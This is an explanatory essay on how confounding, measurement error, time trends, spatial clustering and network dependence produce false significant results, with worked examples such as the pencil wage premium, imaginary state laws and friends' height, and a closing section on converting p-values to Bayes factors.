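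The correlations in that example are large, but weak ones also produce false positives if the sample is big enough. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the false positive rate for a study of 30,000 people in which the confounder's correlations with the exposure and the outcome are only 0.2. If the reliability of the measures is 0.8, which psychologists usually consider good, the rate is 25%. If it is 0.4, typical of a single survey question, the rate is 76%. These calculations assume that the exposure is measured as badly as the confounder, so at very low reliability the study can hardly detect anything and the false positive rate drops again.

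Two measures of the same thing can also look like two separate causes. Davey Smith and Phillips give the example of blood pressure and stroke. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and many studies measure it only once. An enlarged heart muscle, which often develops after years of high blood pressure, is another rough sign of a person's usual level. Each therefore adds information that the other lacks, and both can predict stroke "independently" even if usual blood pressure is the only cause. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, two measures of a single trait each have a reliability of 0.8, and the trait correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 people, both measures are statistically significant more than 65% of the time.

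In their 1991 paper *How independent are "independent" effects?*, Phillips and Davey Smith applied this reasoning to a debate about heart disease. Some researchers thought that HDL cholesterol protected against it, and others that triglycerides, another kind of blood fat, caused it. The two are highly correlated, and researchers measure both with error. Phillips and Davey Smith concluded that conventional studies were unlikely to settle which one mattered. As they recount in *Correlation without a cause*, the consensus that HDL was "good cholesterol" nevertheless grew stronger in the following years.

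Genetic studies later gave that consensus little support. These studies compare people who inherited different variants of genes that affect blood fats, and which variants a person inherits is close to random. *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions* (Burgess, Freitag and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier genetic studies had implicated triglycerides, while those studies' estimates for HDL were compatible with no effect. The paper's own estimate suggested a weak protective effect, so HDL may still do some good.

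Residual confounding can also be the wrong explanation for an association. In 1992 Davey Smith and Phillips suggested that it might account for the association between smoking and cervical cancer, because smokers had more sexual partners on average and questionnaires about sexual behaviour are a poor measure of exposure to an infection. But later studies tested women for the virus responsible, and among those who carried it, smokers still had a higher risk of the cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer now lists smoking as a cause of cervical cancer.

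One remedy is to measure the confounder more than once. Davey Smith and Phillips argue that researchers should often study fewer people and examine each one repeatedly. In the example above, averaging two measurements would raise the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82 and cut the leftover correlation from 0.14 to 0.09. With 500 people measured twice, the expected t-statistic would be about 2.0, compared with 4.6 for 1,000 people measured once.

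Researchers can also include measurement error in the model. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the reliability of a measure from several questions about the same thing. With only one question, the researcher has to assume a reliability, but can try a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

*Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) proposes a test for cases in which the confounder is recorded only through a stand-in. In its simulations, ordinary adjustment for the stand-in still gave too many false positives, while the new test kept them under control in large samples. The test assumes, among other things, that the stand-in does not affect the outcome.

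### Pencils, chairs and computers

In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who did not. Pay gaps had widened during the 1980s, and many economists thought new technology was the reason. Krueger's result seemed to be direct evidence for this.

DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested the method with three German surveys, each covering nearly 30,000 workers. The surveys listed the tools that people used in their jobs, which made it possible to run the same regression for a computer, a pencil or a hammer. All the regressions adjusted for schooling, work experience, sex, marriage, part-time work, city residence and civil service employment. The wage differences in the 1985–86 survey were approximately as follows:

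| Used at work | Wage difference | Wage difference after also adjusting for occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 15.7% | 7.6% |
| Calculator | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| Telephone | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| Pen or pencil | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Chair (mostly sitting) | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| Hammer or other hand tool | −8.7% | not reported |

The estimate for pencils is more than 18 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In the 1979 survey, pencil use was associated with 12.2% higher wages, slightly more than the 11.2% for computer use.

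Hardly anyone believes that employers pay people more for using a pencil or a chair. DiNardo and Pischke argue that people who use these things earn more because they tend to do office work, which pays better and employs people with skills that the survey did not record. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, skills that raised pay by 30% and were 37 percentage points more common among pencil users would produce a false effect of 11%.

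Adding more control variables did not eliminate the pencil premium. Adjusting for 745 detailed occupations still left half of it. For 1979, DiNardo and Pischke also had people's school marks in German and mathematics and their fathers' occupations. Adding these to a regression that already included whether people knew how to use a computer reduced the premium only from 10.6% to 9.6%. School marks are presumably a poor measure of the skills that employers pay for. DiNardo and Pischke note that pencil use still carried information about pay that marks and family background did not.

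The computer premium itself also looked doubtful. In 1979 about a tenth of German workers knew how to use computers but did not use one at work, and they too earned about 14% more than workers who did not know how. When DiNardo and Pischke adjusted for both knowledge and occupation, using a computer at work made no difference to pay. People who had learned about computers by 1979 may have been unusually enterprising, and employers may have been paying for that quality.

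DiNardo and Pischke accept that computers may raise wages, but argue that the regression would have shown a premium either way. They write that if a research assistant had mistakenly supplied the pencil variable instead of the computer variable, the analyst probably could not have told from the wage results.

Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the 1998–99 survey. With all the tools in one regression, the pencil premium had fallen to 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, while the computer premium was 14.6%. Spitz-Oener suggests that computers had taken over routine tasks and moved their users towards analysis, negotiation and other well-paid work, and that pencils had no such effect.

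This difference between computers and pencils is real, but confounding could also explain it. By 1998–99, 92% of workers used a pencil, compared with 66% in 1991–92. The increase is so large that a change in the survey's wording may explain part of it. In 1979, pencil users and computer users had held similar jobs, as office workers, technicians and sales clerks. By the late 1990s, pencil users were more often mechanics, masons or nurses. Pencil use no longer indicated office work, so its false effect on wages should have disappeared whether or not computers raise pay. Sitting at work was still associated with 6.5% higher wages, even after adjustment for computers and the other tools.

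Spitz-Oener also adjusted for the tasks people performed, the size and performance of their companies, and 77 occupational groups. The computer premium was then about 8%. Some of that adjustment may be excessive, because if computers help people get better jobs, adjusting for the job removes part of the real effect. The true figure could be above or below 8%, and it can't be determined from the survey alone.

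### Nearly everything is correlated

DiNardo and Pischke chose pencils because the result would be absurd, but in social data almost any choice would have produced some association. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this the "crud factor", and wrote in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) that "everything correlates to some extent with everything else."

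Meehl's main example is a 1966 questionnaire given to 57,000 final-year high school pupils in Minnesota. Meehl and a colleague, David Lykken, compared 15 variables, including father's occupation, number of siblings, religion, leisure activities and plans after school. All 105 pairs were significantly associated. When they split the leisure activities and school clubs into separate items, they had 45 variables and 990 pairs, and 92% of the pairs were significantly associated. Baptist pupils were more likely than Lutherans to enjoy dancing (83% against 68%). Even among Lutherans, 67% of those in one branch of the church sang or played an instrument, against 58% in another.

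A personality questionnaire gave similar results. Among about 25,000 patients of each sex, men's and women's answers differed significantly on 507 of its 550 items, including "I think Lincoln was greater than Washington."

Chance would have made about 5% of these comparisons significant, so the number of comparisons cannot explain results like these. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology on the subject, includes a simulation of 1,000 independent variables with 1,000 observations each, in which only 0.2% of the pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1. Meehl stresses that the Minnesota associations are real. Income, upbringing, genes and many other causes each affect a large number of traits, and these causes are correlated with each other.

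The same is true of health data. In *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007) found widespread correlations among 96 characteristics of British women aged 60 to 79, including characteristics that seem unrelated. They argue that these correlations are why observational studies have so often produced misleading claims about the causes of disease.

Meehl then asks how often a worthless theory would pass a test. In his example, a psychologist draws a theory at random from one pot and two variables from another, then arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. If the average correlation between variables in the field is 0.3, and the study compares two groups of 37 people, which Meehl found to be a typical size, the study has a 64% chance of detecting the correlation. The predicted direction is right only half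 the time, so the theory is "confirmed" about one time in three, whereas most readers would assume one in twenty.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.3, and Meehl admits that nobody knows the true average. The Minnesota percentages don't establish it, because with 57,000 people even a correlation of 0.01 is significant. If the average were 0.1, the same calculation would give a worthless theory only about a 9% chance of confirmation with groups of 37, but a 49% chance with groups of 1,000. As samples grow, the chance approaches one half, however weak the correlations are, unless they are exactly zero.

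For this reason, better data can make a test easier to pass. As measurements improve, a theory that predicts a specific number, as Einstein's did for starlight, has more chances to fail, but a theory that predicts only that two things are related becomes more likely to pass, even if it is false. Meehl's calculation uses unadjusted correlations. Adjustment makes them smaller but is unlikely to reduce them to exactly zero, because the variables share so many causes, most of them unrecorded or badly recorded.

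### Why false causes replicate

Ramos turns this into a mathematical result. Suppose the real cause of an outcome goes unrecorded, perhaps because nobody has thought of it, and also influences many things that researchers do record. Each of those things will be correlated with the outcome, even though none of them affects it. For instance, cautious people might live longer and also floss, wear seat belts and file their tax returns early. If no survey measured caution, filing early would be one of many things associated with a long life.

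Now imagine researchers who test the recorded variables one by one. Whenever an association is significant, they conclude that the variable is at least partly a cause, on the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding. Ramos proves that as the data grow, the probability that they will declare a non-causal variable to be a cause tends to one. The proof has four steps:

1. As researchers record more variables, they eventually include one that the hidden cause influences.
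2. That variable's association with the outcome is not zero.
3. The probability that a standard test detects any non-zero association tends to one as the sample grows.
4. The researchers interpret every association they detect as causal, so they will call this one causal.

The researchers in this argument have not searched for a lucky result or hidden their failures. Correcting for multiple testing would not help, because the p-value eventually falls below any threshold. Their finding will also replicate, because the hidden cause affects the next study too. Most of the star sign associations in Ontario did not replicate in a second test, but nearly all of them would have if a strong hidden confounder had produced them.

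The conclusion follows almost directly from the premises, since the researchers agree in advance to call every significant association a cause. Its importance depends on how many real researchers do this. Ramos concedes that it is "overly pessimistic" to assume that nobody ever records the true cause. But researchers more commonly record it imperfectly and adjust for it, and Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations show that the false positive rate still approaches 100% as the sample grows. A skeptic who allows for this bias will therefore learn less and less from each additional thousand people.

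Ramos contrasts the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with more familiar statistical assumptions. A t-test, for example, assumes normally distributed data. This is never exactly true, but moderate departures usually do little harm, and severe ones are visible in the data. An unmeasured confounder may be harmless or may account for the entire association, and the data can look the same either way. Researchers can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result, but they need knowledge from outside the study to decide whether one that strong exists.

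### Patients who took their placebo

A hidden confounder can matter just as much in medicine. The Coronary Drug Project was a large American trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. One of the drugs, clofibrate, did not work. About 20% of the men who received it died within five years, compared with 21% of those who received a placebo.

In 1980 the project's researchers compared death rates between men who had taken at least 80% of their capsules and men who had taken fewer. The rates were 15% and 25% in the clofibrate group, and 15% and 28% in the placebo group. The difference in the placebo group had a p-value below one in a trillion. The similar difference in the clofibrate group was therefore not good evidence that the drug saved lives.

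The trial had assigned the capsules at random, but the men decided whether to take them, so this comparison is observational. After the researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, the death rates were about 16% for the men who took their placebo faithfully and 26% for the others. The adjustment had removed less than a third of the gap. Nobody seriously proposed that the placebo prevented that many deaths, although a placebo might improve how people feel.

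For decades, researchers cited this result as proof that no adjustment could make such comparisons trustworthy. The epidemiologists Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán disagreed and reanalysed the trial's data in 2016 and 2018. They noted that the original adjustment used only information from the start of the trial. A man might develop heart failure in the third year, stop taking his capsules because of it and die in the fourth, and the adjustment would not account for his heart failure.

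Murray and Hernán also used the records from follow-up visits. They estimated how likely each man was to keep taking his capsules given his health up to that point, and gave more weight to men whose behaviour was unusual for their medical history. After this weighting, men who took their capsules and men who did not had similar recorded histories. In the 2016 analysis, the gap in death rates shrank to about 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In 2018, more refined methods gave estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points, depending on the model.

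Adjustment can therefore succeed when researchers record the right confounders repeatedly and use them. But the confidence intervals in the 2018 analysis were more than 20 points wide, so they do not rule out a gap as large as the original one. Murray and Hernán also knew that the true effect of a placebo on deaths should be close to zero, so they could tell that adjusting for the 40 initial characteristics was not enough. A researcher comparing faithful and unfaithful users of a real drug does not know the true effect in advance, and could easily have stopped at those 40.

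## How do trends, places and friendships create false effects?

A study with no hidden confounder and only one test can still produce a tiny p-value for a relationship that does not exist. This happens when the observations resemble one another and the test treats them as independent. In the extreme case, someone mistakenly pastes the same 100 records into a file ten times, and the software counts 1,000 people. The estimate stays the same, but its standard error shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A t-statistic of 1, which is not statistically significant, becomes 3.2, with a p-value of about 0.002.

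Ordinary dependence is a weaker form of the same problem. This year's price of bread is mostly last year's price of bread, so another year of records adds less than a whole new observation. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, quote a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall from which one can work out how much less. Suppose two unrelated series each last *n* years, and each carries over a fraction of its departure from the average from one year to the next. Call the fractions φ₁ and φ₂. The variance of the correlation between the two series is then approximately:

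(1/*n*) × (1 + φ₁φ₂) / (1 − φ₁φ₂)

Suppose two unrelated yearly series carry over fractions φ₁ and φ₂ of each year's deviation from the mean into the next year. The variance of their correlation is then larger than the 1/*n* expected for independent observations. The effective sample size, or the number of independent years to which the *n* years are equivalent, is only *n* × (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂). If both fractions are 0.5, 50 years are equivalent to 30. If both are 0.8, they are equivalent to 11, and if both are 0.9, about five. At 0.8, an analyst who used the ordinary test would find a significant correlation between the unrelated series roughly 35% of the time.

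The formula multiplies the two fractions, so dependence in one variable does no harm if the other varies at random from year to year. The false correlations are as likely to be negative as positive, whereas a confounder biases the estimate in the same direction every time.

### Church weddings and the death rate

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages fell, and so did the death rate. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) calculated a correlation of 0.95 between the two. If the 46 years were independent and there were no real relationship, the standard error would be 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed correlation is 6.45 times that, so the odds against getting it by chance would be many millions to one.

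Yule imagined an enthusiast explaining that scientific thinking had both emptied the churches and improved public health. That would make the spread of science a confounder. Yule thought the correlation was "simply a fluke", and that a much longer record would show hardly any correlation. Someone could still argue that modern life changed both weddings and mortality. The significance test can't settle this, because it assumes that a high value in one year makes a high value in the next no more likely, which is wrong for both series. The Church's share of weddings fell for years on end. In the first half of the period only one year's death rate was below the average, and in the second half only five were above it.

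To see how far trends could mislead, Yule drew two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle, their correlation is zero. But if the cycle takes centuries and the records cover only a few decades, each wave looks nearly like a straight line. The correlation is then close to +1 if both are rising or both falling, and close to −1 if one is rising and the other falling. Yule worked out how often each correlation would occur if the records began at a random point in the cycle. The most common values were those furthest from the true correlation of zero, even when the records covered most of a cycle, whereas independent observations most often give values near the truth.

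Granger and Newbold did the same with series that have no pattern. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step, like a gambler's running total from betting on a fair coin. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The t-statistic was above 2 in 77 of the 100 regressions. Its average size was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8, and they estimated that an analyst would need a t-statistic of about 11 to call a result significant at the 0.05 level.

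Adding more explanatory variables made the problem worse. In a second set of simulations, one random walk seemed to explain another, unrelated walk 76% of the time, and five walks together seemed to explain another unrelated walk 96% of the time.

When Granger and Newbold used the change from each step to the next instead of the level, the rates fell to 8% and 6%. The ordinary test works on these changes because the steps of a random walk are independent. They also describe a regression that used the money supply and other expenditure to explain British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962. It accounted for 99% of the variation in the level of spending but none of the variation in its yearly changes.

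Granger and Newbold recommend analyzing changes rather than levels for smooth economic series, but they don't consider this a universal solution. Two things that really move together over decades may show little connection from one year to the next, so an analyst who looked only at changes could miss the relationship. They suggest analyzing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

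### Addicted to milk

Persistence can also imitate a specific economic theory. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts plan ahead. In their theory of rational addiction, smoking today makes smoking more enjoyable tomorrow, and smokers know this. Someone who expects to smoke a lot next year therefore has more reason to smoke now. Economists usually test the theory with an equation like this one:

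consumption this year = *a* + *b* × consumption last year + *c* × price this year + *d* × consumption next year + error

A positive *b* is supposed to show that past consumption strengthens the desire for more, and a positive *d* is supposed to show foresight, which would distinguish rational addiction from habit.

*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied this method to Canadian national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges appeared to be rationally addictive. Milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

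It is easy to see why with a little algebra. Suppose milk drinkers have no foresight at all, and national consumption simply drifts:

consumption this year = ρ × consumption last year + random shock

Here consumption is measured from its long-run average, and ρ is the fraction that carries over from one year to the next. The best prediction of this year's consumption from the years before and after gives both the same weight, ρ / (1 + ρ²), which is 0.497 when ρ is 0.9. Next year's consumption helps to predict this year's because this year's helped to produce it, but an economist reads the result as evidence that consumers plan ahead.

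The estimates would pass further checks. In the theory, *b* and *d* must add up to less than one, and 0.497 + 0.497 = 0.994. The ratio of *d* to *b* should equal the weight that people give to next year relative to this year. Here it is 1, which is about what one would expect if milk drinkers were very patient.

Future consumption is awkward to put in a regression, so economists usually replace past and future consumption with predictions based on prices. Even with this method, Auld and Grootendorst's simulations were likely to produce false evidence of addiction whenever consumption was highly persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that national time series often can't be used to distinguish rational addiction from persistence.

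Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blame the equation instead. The usual equation states a condition that a rational addict's plan must satisfy from one year to the next, but infinitely many other paths satisfy it too, and on nearly all of them consumption explodes. Dragone and Raggi solved the model for the one path that settles down. On that path, consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, present and future prices. Future consumption no longer appears:

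consumption this year = *a* + *b* × consumption last year + *c* × price last year + *d* × price this year + *e* × price next year + error

Foresight now has to show up in *e*, because people who plan ahead should react this year to a price change coming next year. A series that merely drifts should not show this reaction. When Dragone and Raggi simulated consumers with habits but no foresight, their estimates of *e* were correctly centred on zero.

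They then returned to the Canadian data. Consumption and prices of milk, eggs and cigarettes behaved much like random walks, so before trusting any regression they tested whether each product's consumption and price moved together in the long run. They did. The main results were:

| Product | Effect of last year's consumption (*b*) | Effect of next year's price (*e*) | Standard error of *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
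| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Consumption of all four products is persistent, but only cigarette consumption shows a significant response to future prices. Dragone and Raggi conclude that only cigarettes are rationally addictive.

The new equation removes the main source of the false result, but the evidence about milk is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimate for next year's price is larger for milk than for cigarettes, and it fails the test only because it is so imprecise. The simulated series were 500 periods long, whereas the Canadian records are annual and start in the 1960s. Under the theory, *e* can also be positive or negative, since people who expect a price rise may stock up or start cutting down, and this makes the theory easier to confirm by accident.

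### Imaginary laws

Economists often judge a law by comparing places that passed it with places that did not. If wages rise by 5% in the states with a new law and by 3% elsewhere over the same period, they attribute the extra 2 percentage points to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between states and any changes that affect every state equally.

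Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested the differences-in-differences method on imaginary laws. They used survey data on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. They randomly picked 25 states and a year between 1985 and 1995, pretended those states had passed a law that year, and estimated its effect on wages. They repeated this at least 200 times with new imaginary laws.

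Bertrand and colleagues tested whether made-up state laws appeared to affect women's wages. About 5% of the laws should have shown a significant effect by chance, but 67.5% did. One reason is that the test treated the women as independent, although wages in the same state tend to rise and fall together because women there share a local economy. When the researchers corrected for this by counting each state in each year as one observation, the rate fell only to about 44%.

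The rest of the problem came from the persistence of wages and laws over time. A state whose wages were unusually high one year, allowing for its own average and the national trend, tended to have high wages the next year too (a correlation of 0.51), and still did three years later (0.33). Laws are even more persistent because they stay in force once passed. A state that happened to boom through the 1990s could therefore make an imaginary law from 1990 look like a success for a decade, and the test would treat each of those ten years as separate evidence.

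Bertrand and colleagues confirmed this by removing the persistence of the laws. They let each imaginary law switch on and off, so that it was in force in ten randomly chosen years. Wages were as persistent as before, but only 5% of the laws now had a significant effect, as expected from Kendall's formula when one of the two fractions is zero.

Longer records made matters worse. When they repeated the exercise with 50 states drawn at random from the real ones, the share of imaginary laws with a significant effect grew with the number of years:

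| Years of data | Imaginary laws with a "significant" effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 7 | 15% |
| 11 | 20% |
| 21 | 49% |

Most of the false effects were between 1 and 3% of wages, a believable size for a real policy. When Bertrand and colleagues added a true 2% effect to 21 years of data, they found a significant effect for 66% of the laws. A significant result was therefore only about 1.35 times as common when the law worked as when it did not exist. In a similar simulation with correct standard errors, 32.5% of results were significant when the law worked and 5% when it did not exist, a ratio of 6.5. The correct test detects fewer real effects, but a significant result from it is much stronger evidence that the effect is real.

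The problem was common in published research. Bertrand and colleagues found 92 papers using the method in six economics journals from 1990 to 2000. Sixty-five were exposed to this kind of error, and only five of those tried to correct it. Four of the five assumed a simple pattern of persistence, but with that correction, 24% of imaginary laws still had statistically significant effects in the wage data.

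Two simple remedies worked better. One is to average the years before the law and the years after it, leaving two observations per state. The other, called clustering by state, calculates the standard error in a way that allows for any correlation between years within the same state. Averaging works with as few as ten states, provided the test adjusts for the small number, while clustering needs more. Clustering by state still assumes that states are independent of each other, which is often untrue of neighbouring places.

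### Noise on a map

Many economists have reported that events from centuries ago still shape the places where they happened. In these "persistence" studies, medieval pogroms predict support for the Nazis, the slave trade predicts poverty in modern Africa, and colonial boundaries predict poverty in Peru. The t-statistics are often 4 or more. An analyst who tries different analyses might raise a t-statistic from 1.5 to 2 but could hardly raise it to 5, so critics struggled to attribute these results to a lucky search.

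In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square map and generated two unrelated variables, labelled "Historical Variable" and "Modern Outcome". Both were random noise, but nearby towns had similar values, as real ones do. In one such map, the regression gave a t-statistic of −3.8, with a nominal p-value of 0.0001. Across many simulated maps, 10% produced a t-statistic at least that large, 38% produced one above 2, and 8% produced one above 4. Because nearby towns had similar values, the 250 towns provided only about as much information for estimating an average as 12 independent ones.

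Real maps also have trends. Northern Italy differs from southern Italy in many ways, so any historical variable that changes from north to south will predict all of those differences.

Conley and Kelly then examined 30 published persistence studies, taking one leading regression from each. In 24 of them, they could replace the historical variable with artificial noise. The noise was as smooth as the real variable with its broad trends removed. Shuffling the real values between places would have been an unfair test, because it could give Sweden's history to Argentina and destroy the resemblance between neighbours. In a typical study, the artificial noise was significant under the original method in about a fifth of the simulations.

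The real historical variables still usually did better than the noise. In 17 of the 24 studies, the real variable had a larger t-statistic than at least 95% of the noise variables. In the other seven, more than 5% of the noise variables did at least as well as the real one, and in a study of the long-run effects of missions, about half did.

Simple controls for geography weakened many of the results further. Conley and Kelly added latitude and longitude to the regional studies, and latitude and world region to the global ones. Ten of the 30 results then lost significance at the 0.05 level, even with the original standard errors.

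Their full correction is much stricter. It fits a flexible surface to the map to absorb the trends, then divides the places into a few large regions, usually four, and treats only those regions as independent. After this, two of the 30 results were significant at the 0.05 level, one from a study of the Spanish Inquisition and the other from a study of folklore. In two thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one region when each region was estimated separately.

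The contrast between seven failures out of 24 and 28 out of 30 partly reflects how strict the correction is. With four regions, a t-statistic must exceed 3.2 to be significant, so a real effect of moderate size would often miss the threshold. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any of the studies. The past may matter as much as the economists believe, but data from a few dozen countries that resemble their neighbours are not enough to establish it.

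### Height, acne and headaches among friends

Friends resemble one another too. The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, asked participants to name a close friend who would know how to find them. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used these records to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people over 32 years. In 2007 they reported that obesity spreads from friend to friend, and they later reported the same for smoking, happiness and loneliness.

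In Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, they list three explanations, besides chance, for why friends are alike:

- **Influence:** one friend's weight gain leads the other to gain weight.
- **Choice of friends:** people make friends with those who are already like them, or who are about to become like them.
- **Shared environment:** something affects both friends at once, such as a fast food restaurant opening nearby.

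Only the first is contagion. To isolate it, they used a regression of this kind:

a person's weight now = *a* + *b* × own earlier weight + *c* × friend's weight now + *d* × friend's earlier weight + other characteristics + error

They interpreted *c* as influence. Controlling for the friend's earlier weight is meant to account for people choosing friends of similar weight, but it cannot account for people choosing friends for an unrecorded reason that affects later weight, such as a shared intention to diet. It also cannot account for a new restaurant that could affect both friends' weight.

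Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the same kind of analysis to conditions that should not be contagious. Their data came from a national survey of American adolescents, with between 4,300 and 5,400 participants in each analysis. The results were:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a friend | 95% confidence interval | No effect would be |
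|---|---|---|---|
| Acne | odds multiplied by 1.62 | 0.91 to 2.89 | 1 |
| Headaches | odds multiplied by 1.47 | 0.93 to 2.33 | 1 |
| Height | 0.18 units per unit of the friend's height | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0 |

Only the interval for height rules out the possibility of no effect. (It is not centred on the estimate of 0.18, so there may be a misprint, but an interval centred there with the same upper end would also exclude zero.) The p-values for acne and headaches are about 0.10. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher nevertheless described all three effects as significant. Yale Daily News' *Are your friends making you fat?* (2009) repeated this, as did Harvard IQSS's *Is Height Contagious?*, which called the effects "significant and fairly large". Christakis and Fowler object that their critics reached this conclusion by relaxing the usual significance threshold to 0.10.

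The objection is fair for acne and headaches, though those intervals are also compatible with large false effects. The height result is harder to dismiss. If a method makes height appear to spread between friends, it could make obesity appear to spread for the same reason.

When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for features of the adolescents' surroundings, all three estimates shrank and none remained significant, which points to shared environment. Christakis and Fowler reply that friends in the adolescent survey went to the same school, while many in Framingham had moved apart. In the Framingham data, a friend hundreds of miles away had about the same association with a person's weight as a friend next door, and neighbours who were not friends had none. A local influence, such as a restaurant, could not produce that pattern. But people's tendency to choose similar friends could, because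 people who grew up together may go on having similar habits after one of them moves.

Christakis and Fowler also used the direction of friendship to test for influence. Sometimes one person names another as a friend but is not named in return. If a shared environment made the two alike, it should not matter who named whom. If influence made them alike, people should be affected more by the friends they name than by those who name them. Christakis and Fowler found roughly this order for many behaviours, with the strongest associations between mutual friends. The confidence intervals overlapped in most cases, so the order is suggestive at best. It could also arise without influence if people who tend to be named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

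The mathematician Russell Lyons raises a more basic objection in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine* (2010). He argues that Christakis and Fowler infer influence by ruling out the alternatives, and only speculate about how it works. Such an argument is no stronger than the case against each alternative.

Using the friend's current weight creates another problem. If two friends influence each other, each one's weight is both a cause and an effect of the other's, and a single regression cannot separate the two. Christakis and Fowler therefore also tested whether a change in a friend's weight between two examinations predicted a change in the person's own weight by the next examination. These estimates were less precise but similar in size. Replying to the critics, the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele, Elizabeth Ogburn and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen argued that using earlier changes answers many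 of the technical objections.

VanderWeele calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away each result. The estimates for obesity and quitting smoking were reasonably robust, and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. A fairly weak factor could account for the results on height, acne and headaches. If that is right, the height result shows that the method can produce a false effect, but not that it did so for obesity. Friends' shared diets, incomes and upbringing could still plausibly be strong enough to explain the obesity result.

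Height may not be a perfect test case either. Christakis and Fowler point out that friends could influence adolescents' nutrition, exercise and smoking, which partly determine growth. The adolescents also reported their own heights, and those with tall friends may have exaggerated. *Sex, Sport, IGF-1 and the Community Effect in Height Hypothesis* goes further, drawing on Christakis and Fowler's work to propose that people's social surroundings affect how tall they grow. Still, an effect of 18% of a friend's height seems far larger than such mechanisms could produce.

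Most of this dispute is about bias in the estimates, but the standard errors may also be wrong. Ogburn (2022) warns that ignoring connections between members of a sample, such as the Framingham participants, makes p-values too small and confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose 5,000 people belong to families of five, and the heights of any two relatives have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average height is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for unrelated people, so the sample estimates the average only as precisely as about 1,670 unrelated people would.

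Two traits that cluster in the same network can appear to be related by accident, just as two trends can. Christakis and Fowler adjusted their standard errors for repeated observations of the same person, but not for every way participants might resemble each other. They acknowledge that statisticians are still working out how to calculate standard errors for network data.

Randomised experiments avoid many of these false effects. Christakis and Fowler cite a randomised trial with 61 million Facebook users, which found that people influenced one another online. The trial was about political mobilisation, so it supports the general idea that behaviour can spread between friends, but it doesn't show that obesity does.

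## How much should a significant result change a doubter's mind?

Suppose a researcher avoids all these errors, so that there is one planned test, the observations are independent, and the groups differ only in the supposed cause. A significant result then has only two possible explanations, the claimed effect and chance. Even so, someone who thought the claim very unlikely should usually go on doubting it.

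Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a coin from a shop till lands heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it once in 32 tries on average, so the Bayes factor for a two-headed coin is 32. If one coin in 10,000 has two heads, the five heads raise the odds that this coin is two-headed from 1:9,999 to 32:9,999, which is still a probability of about 0.3%.

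### From a p-value to a Bayes factor

Most claims are vaguer than "this coin has two heads". "The drug works" leaves open how well it works, and the probability of the data depends on that. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (2001), get round this with an upper limit that requires only the p-value. For any p below 1/*e*, or about 0.37:

Bayes factor in favour of an effect ≤ 1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*)

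Here *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* is 0.05, ln *p* is about −3.0, so the limit is 1 / (2.718 × 0.05 × 3.0), or about 2.5. A doubter who started at 1 in 1,000 should therefore move to odds of at most 2.5 to 999, a probability of about 0.25%. Smaller p-values have more effect:

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Highest probability for someone who started at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
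| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 399 | 29% |
| 0.00001 | 3,195 | 76% |

To make the claim more likely true than false, this doubter would need a p-value below about 0.000036.

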